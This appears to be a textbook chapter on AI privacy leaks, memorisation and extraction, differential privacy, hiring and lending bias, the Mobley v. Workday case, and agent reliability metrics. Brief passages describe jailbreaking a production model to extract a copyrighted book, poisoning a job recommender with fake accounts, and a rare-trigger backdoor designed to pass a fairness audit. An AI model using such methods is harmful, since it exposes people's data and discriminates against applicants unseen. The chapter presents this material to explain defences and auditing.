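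Some of these leaks reveal a secret without stating it. In one case, an agent writing to a hospital that was owed money described a person's situation only as a "medical hardship", but the hospital could look up the rest in its own records. In another, a meeting agenda mentioned procedural deviations and remedial action, which was enough for a manager to work out that a confidential audit was under way. A filter that searches for protected text would miss both leaks, because they depend on what the recipient already knows.

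### What a model remembers from its training

The hiring agent leaked a document it had just read, but a model can also reveal information from its training, long after the original document is no longer online. Memorisation means that the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, encode a passage so strongly that the model gives it a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that passage.

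Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, show that this test misses a lot. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the most likely continuation from Meta's Llama 1 13B was slightly wrong, so the usual test would record no memorisation. Yet the model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text, and at least a 35.8% chance of producing either the exact text or one of two near copies. For another model, OLMo 2 32B, counting near copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Near copies matter for privacy because a home address with a comma missing still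 reveals where someone lives.

Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing training data, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover copyrighted books from four models on the market in 2025. They got 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguard. With a jailbreak, they got 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so these figures aren't a fair ranking. Across the eleven copyrighted books, most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text.

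These results show that a commercial model can memorise and reproduce long passages, but not how often it would reproduce a private person's details. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and a famous novel appears on the web many times, whereas someone's medical history may appear only once.

A model can reveal personal data it memorised during training even when nobody attacks it. For example, a user might ask for a sample business letter and receive one containing a real person's name and phone number from the training data. This is a safety failure, but it becomes a security matter if someone questions the model for weeks to collect such details. Both risks come from memorisation, so preventing it reduces both.

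### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a survey or the training of a model. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of data that differ in one record. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

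Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

Changing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If ε and δ were both 0, changing a record would have no effect on these probabilities, so the results would carry no information about the data.

Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, is a simple example. A researcher asks 1,000 shop workers whether they have ever stolen from the till. Each worker secretly flips two coins and gives the opposite of the true answer if both land tails. A worker therefore answers truthfully with probability 3/4. Someone who has stolen says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio between them is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer no, so:

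e^ε = (3/4) / (1/4) = 3, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1

Here δ is zero. Suppose the manager thought there was a 20% chance that a particular worker had stolen. A yes raises the manager's estimate to 43% and a no lowers it to 8%, but the worker can always say that the coins determined the answer.

The researcher can still estimate how common theft is. If *p* is the true share of thieves, the expected share of yes answers is 3/4 × *p* + 1/4 × (1 − *p*), or 1/4 + *p*/2. If 350 of the 1,000 workers say yes, the estimate for *p* is 20%. But the coins make the estimate less precise, and the researcher would need nearly six times as many workers to match the precision of a survey without coins in which everyone answered honestly.

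Developers can train a language model on the same principle. In ordinary training, each example shifts the model's parameters so that the model is more likely to produce that example. In differentially private training, the developer limits the size of each shift, adds up the shifts from a large batch of examples, and mixes in random noise. No single example can then move the parameters far, and the noise hides much of its effect. The model can still learn patterns that appear in thousands of examples.

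Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), each training step used about 518,000 examples on average, and the privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2.0 and δ of about one in nine billion. Adding or removing one example can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most about 7.4. The developers tested about a million passages from the training data and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. Every earlier Gemma model trained without this protection had memorised a detectable amount.

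This privacy protection made the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a trivia test, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8%. VaultGemma's developers estimate that it is about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The guarantee also covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, rather than a person. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate example. For seven copies of one sequence, the limit grows from e^2 to e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is so high that it offers almost no protection. This is a worst case, not an estimate of actual leakage. But the guarantee protects someone whose address appears on many web pages much less than someone whose address appears on one.

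Differential privacy wouldn't have helped Julian, because it limits what a model keeps from its training data, and his criminal record was never in that data. The agent found it in Maya's mail and documents while doing the task. Even VaultGemma could copy the note into an email if it had access to those files and was capable enough to do the task.

Adding noise to the agent's email wouldn't work either. Differential privacy hides individuals inside a group, but Ethan wants to know about particular candidates. If the update read almost the same whatever Julian's file contained, it would protect his criminal record but also hide that he had reached the final interview.

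### Sending only what the task needs

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. It is a principle of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It can apply to what an agent reads or to what it sends. The simplest measure would be to deny the agent access to compliance files, but Maya may need its help with those files in other tasks.

Telling an agent to protect the user's privacy does little to prevent leaks. When Staab and colleagues tested such an instruction on three models, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell.

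Their own method, PrivacyFlow, makes the agent plan before it acts. The agent lists each piece of information it intends to use, who it is about, where it came from and who would receive it. It then considers what each recipient could work out by combining the new information with what they already know. Finally, it carries out the plan, removes unnecessary details, refuses, or asks the user. In the hiring case, a good plan would keep Julian's interview stage and references and drop his record.

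Across six models, this planning reduced the share of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of whole sequences without a leak rose from 37.8% to 68.8%. The agents became less useful, some much more than others. Gemini 3.8 Flash's usefulness score fell from 0.970 to 0.942, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.902 to 0.716. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, planning also took almost four times as long.

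An agent can avoid many mistakes by asking the user for approval, but GPT-5.4 requested it on 89.4% of tasks. In these tests, another model simulated the user and approved most requests. A real person asked for approval on nine tasks out of ten would probably stop reading the requests.

PrivacyFlow relies on the model's judgement at every stage, and nothing outside the model stops it from making a bad plan or departing from a good one. When Staab and colleagues examined 200 remaining failures, about half came from plans that included more detail than necessary, such as a full street address for someone who needed only a ZIP code.

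Information flow control puts the final check in a separate program. Each record has a label listing who may receive it. The program tracks where the data goes and checks the labels whenever the agent tries to share it. Julian's background check would be labeled for recruiting and compliance staff. If the agent tried to email it to Ethan, the program would block the email because he isn't on the list, even if the agent had judged the email appropriate.

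Strict tracking can block too much. Once the agent has read the background check, anything it writes might contain part of it, even a harmless sentence about interview dates. The program needs a way to clear text that doesn't reveal the protected record. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) give this job to a language model in their system, FlowSeal. The model only compares the protected records with the text the agent wants to send, and never sees the agent's conversation. Ordinary software decides when to run the comparison.

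Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against people trying to trick an agent into disclosing information. Stopping them is harder than preventing accidents. FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of protected items. It scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The low leakage is strong evidence for putting the check outside the agent's reasoning, though the language model that clears text can still make mistakes.

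Labels can miss sensitive information, which matters more for accidents than for attacks. A company can easily label a background check or a payroll file, but it is much less likely to label a remark in an email that an applicant prefers not to travel. Agents leak preferences far more often than card numbers. Information flow control therefore probably works best for formal records, and the agent still has to use its own judgement for much of the rest.

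### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Sometimes the company that holds users' data decides to pass it on, which safeguards inside the AI system can't prevent. Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and set out to sell its business. The conversations were among its most valuable assets. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, from November 2026, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Chats with these characters can include confessions, details of relationships and discussions of self-harm.

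The 42 attorneys general objected mainly to the terms. Under the plan, they said, the buyer wouldn't have to honour the existing privacy policy, users couldn't delete their data before the transfer, and nothing would prevent the buyer from reselling it. The buyer was also hard to assess. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Character.AI chose a company called Smirks and Pangs as its opening bidder one day after that company was formed. The judge made Character.AI reveal the company's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors.

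Both sides relied on the privacy policy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the attorneys general quoted the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information". According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that the policy already permitted the transfer. Both positions are possible if selling data differs from selling a whole business that holds data.

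Character.AI drew this distinction on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. The company said this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner would keep the service running and users would keep their characters and chat histories. It also said the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer, which answers part of the objection. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the hearing is due on December 7 and 8.

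In terms of contextual integrity, the sale changes the recipient of the chats but not their subjects or the type of information. The company argues that the transmission principle also stays the same, because the chats will still serve the conversations people wrote them for. The attorneys general see no guarantee of this. If the buyer trained another product on the chats or sold them to an advertiser, it would be using them under conditions that users never accepted. The company said the buyer was committed to high privacy standards, but a binding term in the sale would protect users better than a statement of intent.

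The theory alone can't settle the matter, because the norms for this setting are still unclear. Some users may have treated a character as a diary or a therapist, and others as a game run by a company that could be sold.

The technical methods offer little help here. Differential privacy could stop a future model from memorising the chats, but the buyer would still have the originals. Information flow control enforces rules that a system's owner sets, and the owner would be the buyer. Data minimisation could have helped if Character.AI had applied it earlier, since the company can't transfer chats it has already deleted. But people returned to the same characters for weeks or months, and deleting old conversations would have removed part of their reason for using the service.

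## How is bias measured and reduced, and why do security tests miss it?

Withholding personal details can protect people's privacy, but a system can still treat groups unequally, even if nobody attacks it and nothing malfunctions. The hiring-software company pymetrics judged job applicants by how they played a set of online games, so its models didn't use names or résumés. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that in about one position in ten, the models still recommended Black applicants at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group.

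### How bias enters a system

A model that learns from past decisions also learns the preferences behind them. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool had learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's".

Bias can also come from labels, the answers that a model learns to reproduce. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. A "suitable" applicant was therefore someone who played like the existing staff. If an employer had long overlooked good candidates from one group, few people from that group would be among the employees used as examples.

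The choice of what to predict can also introduce bias. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score, even if the program predicted costs accurately.

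A measurement can have a similar flaw. One pymetrics game measures applicants' tolerance for risk by having them pop balloons. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), a researcher who studied the company's data said that risk looks very different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal.

Finally, bias depends on how people use a system. When researchers cut résumés down to a name and a job title, biased outcomes rose by 22.2%, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. This puts people with little work history at a disadvantage. Employers who use the same screening supplier can also repeat each other's rejections. Among people who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at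 the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none.

Any of these systems could pass a security test, since its records may be confidential, its data unaltered and its service always available. Khlaaf argues that safety work has to consider harm from a system that meets its specification, because the specification itself may be the problem.

### Three measures of fairness

The simplest measure compares how often each group gets a favourable result:

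selection-rate ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (selection rate of the most-selected group)

Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues use the usual test. For selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ in groups of size *n*₁ and *n*₂, with *p* the selection rate of both groups together:

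*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

The difference is significant if *z* is 1.96 or higher, or −1.96 or lower. Suppose an employer selects 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men. The ratio is 0.6, but *z* is only about −0.9, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, the ratio is the same but *z* is about −9.1.

The result also depends on which applications the auditor counts together. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and another 1,000 of each apply for finance jobs. A system recommends 800 Black and 500 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, but 300 Black and 600 white applicants for the finance jobs. Overall it recommends 55% of each group, a ratio of 1.0, but in finance it recommends Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, a ratio of 0.5.

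Something like this happened at pymetrics. Across 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022, its models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.62% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.32% failed it for Asian applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black people went to positions that failed. If the models for those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-selected group, another 40,833 of their applications would have passed screening.

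About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated it. They therefore think they underestimated the total number of people affected. Their 10.62% figure also includes a correction for testing many positions at once. Without the correction, it would be 17.6%.

The selection-rate ratio ignores whether the decisions were right. Two other measures compare a system's predictions with what actually happens. Suppose a lender uses a model to flag applicants who are likely to default, and refuses them loans. Equal error rates require that people who would repay have the same chance of a wrongful flag in groups A and B, and that people who would default have the same chance of escaping one:

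Pr[flagged | would repay, A] = Pr[flagged | would repay, B]

Pr[not flagged | would default, A] = Pr[not flagged | would default, B]

The vertical bar means "given that". Equal predictive value requires that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups:

Pr[would default | flagged, A] = Pr[would default | flagged, B]

### Why the measures conflict

A lender usually can't meet all of these requirements, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B would default. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

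| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who would repay is four times as likely to be wrongly refused. A formula from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova shows why. If *b* is the share of a group that would default (the base rate), *v* is the predictive value and *t* is the share of defaulters the model catches, then:

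false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never catches a defaulter.

The lender can equalise the false positive rates only if another measure gets worse. Suppose it sets both rates at 20% and still catches 80% of defaulters in each group. In group B it would then flag 160 people who would default and 160 who would repay, so only half of its flags there would be correct. If it instead lowers the rate in group A to 5% and keeps the predictive value at 80%, it will catch only 100 of that group's 500 defaulters.

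Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for systems that give people risk scores. Such systems can't meet three comparable requirements at once unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Both results bear on a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to assess defendants. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not charged with a new crime, 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people had received a higher-risk rating. The program's maker replied that a rating was about equally accurate for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica's figures were also right.

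A borrower who would have repaid cares about the false positive rate, while the lender cares more about whether the borrowers it flags would default. Many writers conclude that someone has to make a value judgment about whose concern matters more, since mathematics can't determine this.

The philosopher Brian Hedden replies that unequal error rates need not be unfair. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads. A forecaster predicts heads whenever that chance is above half. If the people are in two rooms and the coins in one room are more biased towards heads, the error rates will differ between the rooms, even though the forecaster has treated everyone alike and used all the available information. This is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of discrimination. But a lender doesn't know each applicant's true chance of default, and its estimates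 may come from biased data.

Others question the base rates. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the groups will have different arrest rates even if they commit crimes at the same rate. It may then be better to correct the data before choosing between measures of bias.

Better prediction also reduces the conflict. If the model caught 95% of defaulters and 95% of its flags were right, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, and the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75. These replies make the choice easier in some cases, but the lender still has to decide which errors matter most.

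### What audits of language models have found

The pymetrics models were not language models, and audits of language models have given mixed results. A University of Washington audit tested three language models that match résumés to job descriptions by comparing numerical representations of the text. They favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. The newer chat models that Gao and colleagues tested showed no preference for white names, so an employer can't assume that an audit of one model applies to another.

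Lending raises the same problem. In a 2024 experiment, Donald Bowen and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate. The models tested are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

Language models have also introduced a newer bias, which favors résumés written by AI. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves, even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. The bias against résumés written by humans ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) likewise reports a preference independent of the candidate's quality.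 People who write their own résumés aren't a legally protected group. But if older applicants use AI less, a model with this preference would put them at a disadvantage without using their age.

### Do human reviewers correct the bias?

Employers often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people and 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The main candidates were equally qualified men whose names and memberships indicated their race. Some participants saw recommendations that the researchers had designed to favour one race.

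People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. HR Dive reports that they followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and severely biased ones only slightly less closely. The direction of the bias made little difference, so they were probably deferring to the system more than acting on their own prejudices.

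Professional recruiters in Denmark did better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. Its recruiters can review a list of candidates recommended by AI, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves, or do both. Recruiters working without the AI produced lists that were fairer to women and men than the AI's. Recruiters who checked the AI's list first and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest results.

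These recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of jobs. They also couldn't see candidates' names, photos or gender. The two studies are compatible because participants in the American experiment could only choose from a short list under time pressure, while the Danish recruiters could look for people the AI had missed. Reviewers who see only the AI's choices have little chance of correcting its omissions.

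### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the main American lawsuit over AI hiring, no one has alleged that the software was attacked. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and every application failed. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He was also rejected for a job whose qualifications allegedly matched those of the contract role he was already doing for the same company.

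Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it wasn't covered by laws that apply to employers and employment agencies.

In 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in part in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, because its software recommended some applicants and rejected others. A vendor can therefore be liable as an employer's agent. Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it found workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional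 discrimination.

To explain why agents should be liable, the judge imagined a vendor whose tool screened out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. Because the employers didn't know, they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless agents could be.

The order decided only that Mobley could proceed, and he still has to prove his allegations. His remaining federal claims rest on disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms one group, regardless of intent. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to stop using this theory, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes, but the private lawsuit has continued.

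In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective claim about age. In 2026 she made several further rulings:

- In March she held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately.
- On June 1 the court ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
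- On June 22 she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also kept a claim that the software used signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

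The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of much larger groups. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Workday disputes this and says its tools consider only qualifications.

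On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence for most of the 15,000 that its AI features scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

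This last argument weakens the inference from any one person's rejections, since employers also reject people without AI. But it doesn't show whether the features reduced the selection rate for older, Black or disabled applicants, which is the main question. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because, according to Workday, the data the parties exchanged contained no ages. Nobody outside Workday can see its bias tests. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

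### What reduces bias

Removing names and other direct signs of group membership is the easiest remedy, but a model can often infer membership from other details. Mobley's résumé, for example, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. Amazon's engineers reportedly stopped their tool from penalising particular words, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't start penalising others.

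Changing what a model predicts can reduce bias much more. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker of the hospital program to have it predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. The equivalent in hiring might be to test applicants on samples of the actual work instead of balloon games.

A developer can also build fairness into training. In the notation used earlier for average loss, a constraint based on the four-fifths rule looks like this:

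min over *θ* of E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], subject to selection-rate ratio ≥ 0.8 for every group

The company pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model by adding constraints, and researchers it funded confirmed that seven models had them. Many positions still failed the test. A likely reason is that a constraint holds for the people in the developer's data, while the applicants for a particular job may be different. The constraints may still have helped, since nobody knows how many positions would have failed without them.

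Adjusting cutoffs requires no retraining. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed in 2016 that a decision-maker can equalise error rates by setting a different cutoff for each group. American law forbids employers to set different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, but they can lower the cutoff for everyone. If a cutoff passes 60% of one group and 40% of another, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.67. A lower cutoff that passes 85% and 70% raises the ratio to 0.82, but recruiters then have more applications to read.

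A developer can instruct a language model to avoid bias. In the mortgage experiment, such an instruction almost eliminated the racial gap in approvals. The instruction is easy to add, but its effect may not carry over to other models and tasks, so the deployer has to measure it.

Training the human reviewers helps a little. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.

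Systems in use still need to be audited after these remedies are applied, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend a separate audit for each position. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, so a system like the one in the warehouse and finance example could pass. Many employers have also avoided the requirement by deciding that the law doesn't cover them. Auditors need to know which groups people belong to, so a company that collects no data on race or age will find it hard to detect bias.

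### When an attacker causes the bias

An attacker can create bias on purpose by corrupting the data a model learns from, which is called poisoning. Jobindex trains its recommendation model partly on whether candidates respond positively to the jobs it suggests. Suppose an attacker creates thousands of fake accounts for female engineers on a similar site and uses them to turn down every engineering job. The model may learn that women don't want these jobs and stop recommending them to women.

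The attacker has used the site as any member of the public could, so a test for break-ins would find nothing. A check for fake accounts might detect thousands of similar profiles. An audit of selection rates would show that women were getting fewer recommendations, but not whether an attacker or ordinary historical bias was the cause.

A more careful attacker could make the bias appear only with a trigger, such as mention of a particular trade union. Suppose the model normally recommends half of 5,000 women and half of 5,000 men. Fifty of the women mention the union, and the attack makes the model reject all of them, including 25 it would otherwise have recommended. The selection rate for women falls only from 50% to 49.5%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 0.99, so the model passes the audit.

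| Test | Bias with no attacker | Poisoning against a whole group | Poisoning with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for break-ins | Misses it | Finds it only if the attacker needs to break in | Finds it only if the attacker needs to break in |
| Check of where training data came from | Usually misses it | May find the false data | May find the false data |
| Overall accuracy | Often misses it | Often misses it | Almost always misses it |
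| Selection rates for each position | Finds large gaps | Finds large gaps, but not their cause | Usually misses it |
| Paired applications that differ in one detail | Finds bias linked to that detail | Finds bias linked to that detail | Finds it only if the pair includes the trigger |

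## How is reliability shown where errors cost lives, liberty or money?

A system can treat every group alike and still give dangerous advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of race or sex on the advice from OpenAI's health service, although the sample was too small to rule one out. But in just over half of its responses to emergencies, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to hospital at once. These errors occurred without any attack, so the service could have passed every security test and still made them.

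### Beyond average accuracy

Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right. Two AI agents could each handle 60% of refund requests correctly but fail in different ways. One might always succeed on the same 60%, so the company can learn which requests to send to its staff. The other might have a 60% chance of getting any request right, so the company can't tell which answers to check.

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors have long treated reliability as more than an average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted their approach to AI agents. They left attacks out and measured four things:

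| Measure | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost | They ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changes that shouldn't matter | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made some of its tools fail |
| Predictability | Whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong | They asked for its confidence after each task and compared that with the result |
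| Safety, in a narrow sense | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | They had a language model look for violations, such as a wrong refund, and rate them |

The score for consistency of results is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. On a task run five times, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because its results are just as consistent, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

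Inconsistency can also help people who repeat a request. If an agent wrongly approves a refund three times in five, a customer who makes five requests has a 99% chance of at least one approval. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls such behaviour a security vulnerability even without an adversary, because the agent enforces the company's rules unevenly. A test for stolen passwords or injected instructions wouldn't find it.

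The robustness score is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when customers reword their requests scores 0.85.

Predictability has two parts. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about the ones it gets wrong. The researchers combine the two in one formula, where *c* is the agent's confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

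predictability = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

An agent that gets 70% of tasks right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. It scores 0.79, while an agent with the same accuracy that reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong scores 0.97.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, which ranges from 0.25 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. But the safety score can also hide them, because an agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1% of its tasks still scores 0.99.

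Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports tests of 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but rewording the instructions cut one agent's accuracy by 24%. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

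Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress brought only small gains in reliability. Their scale is part of the reason, because robustness makes up a third of the overall score and even the weakest agents scored at least 0.84 on it, which left little room to improve. The best agent's score is less than half as far from perfect as the worst agent's. The finding about discrimination is more worrying, because an agent that can't recognise when it is likely to fail can't ask for help.

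In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also consider the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. A straight-line projection of their results has agents reaching perfect reliability in three years, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. This is their judgement, which their tests can't confirm.

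### Long tasks and rare failures

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting twenty in a row right is:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If errors are independent, an agent must get each step right about 99.95% of the time to complete twenty steps 99% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all twenty about 82% of the time. Independence is close to the worst case, because that figure can't fall below 80% however the errors are related, and it could be as high as 99% if all the errors fell in the same few runs. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will also do better than the 82% estimate.

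Showing that failures are rare takes a large number of tests. Suppose a hospital tries a system on 3,000 independent cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^3000. The highest rate that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/3000 = 1/1000

The hospital can therefore claim only that the system fails no more than about once in 1,000 cases. With 100,000 patients a year, that could still mean 100 failures. One failure during the test would raise that limit to about 1 in 630.

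Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same calculation, testing for that would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore also have to use the aircraft's design to argue that it meets the target.

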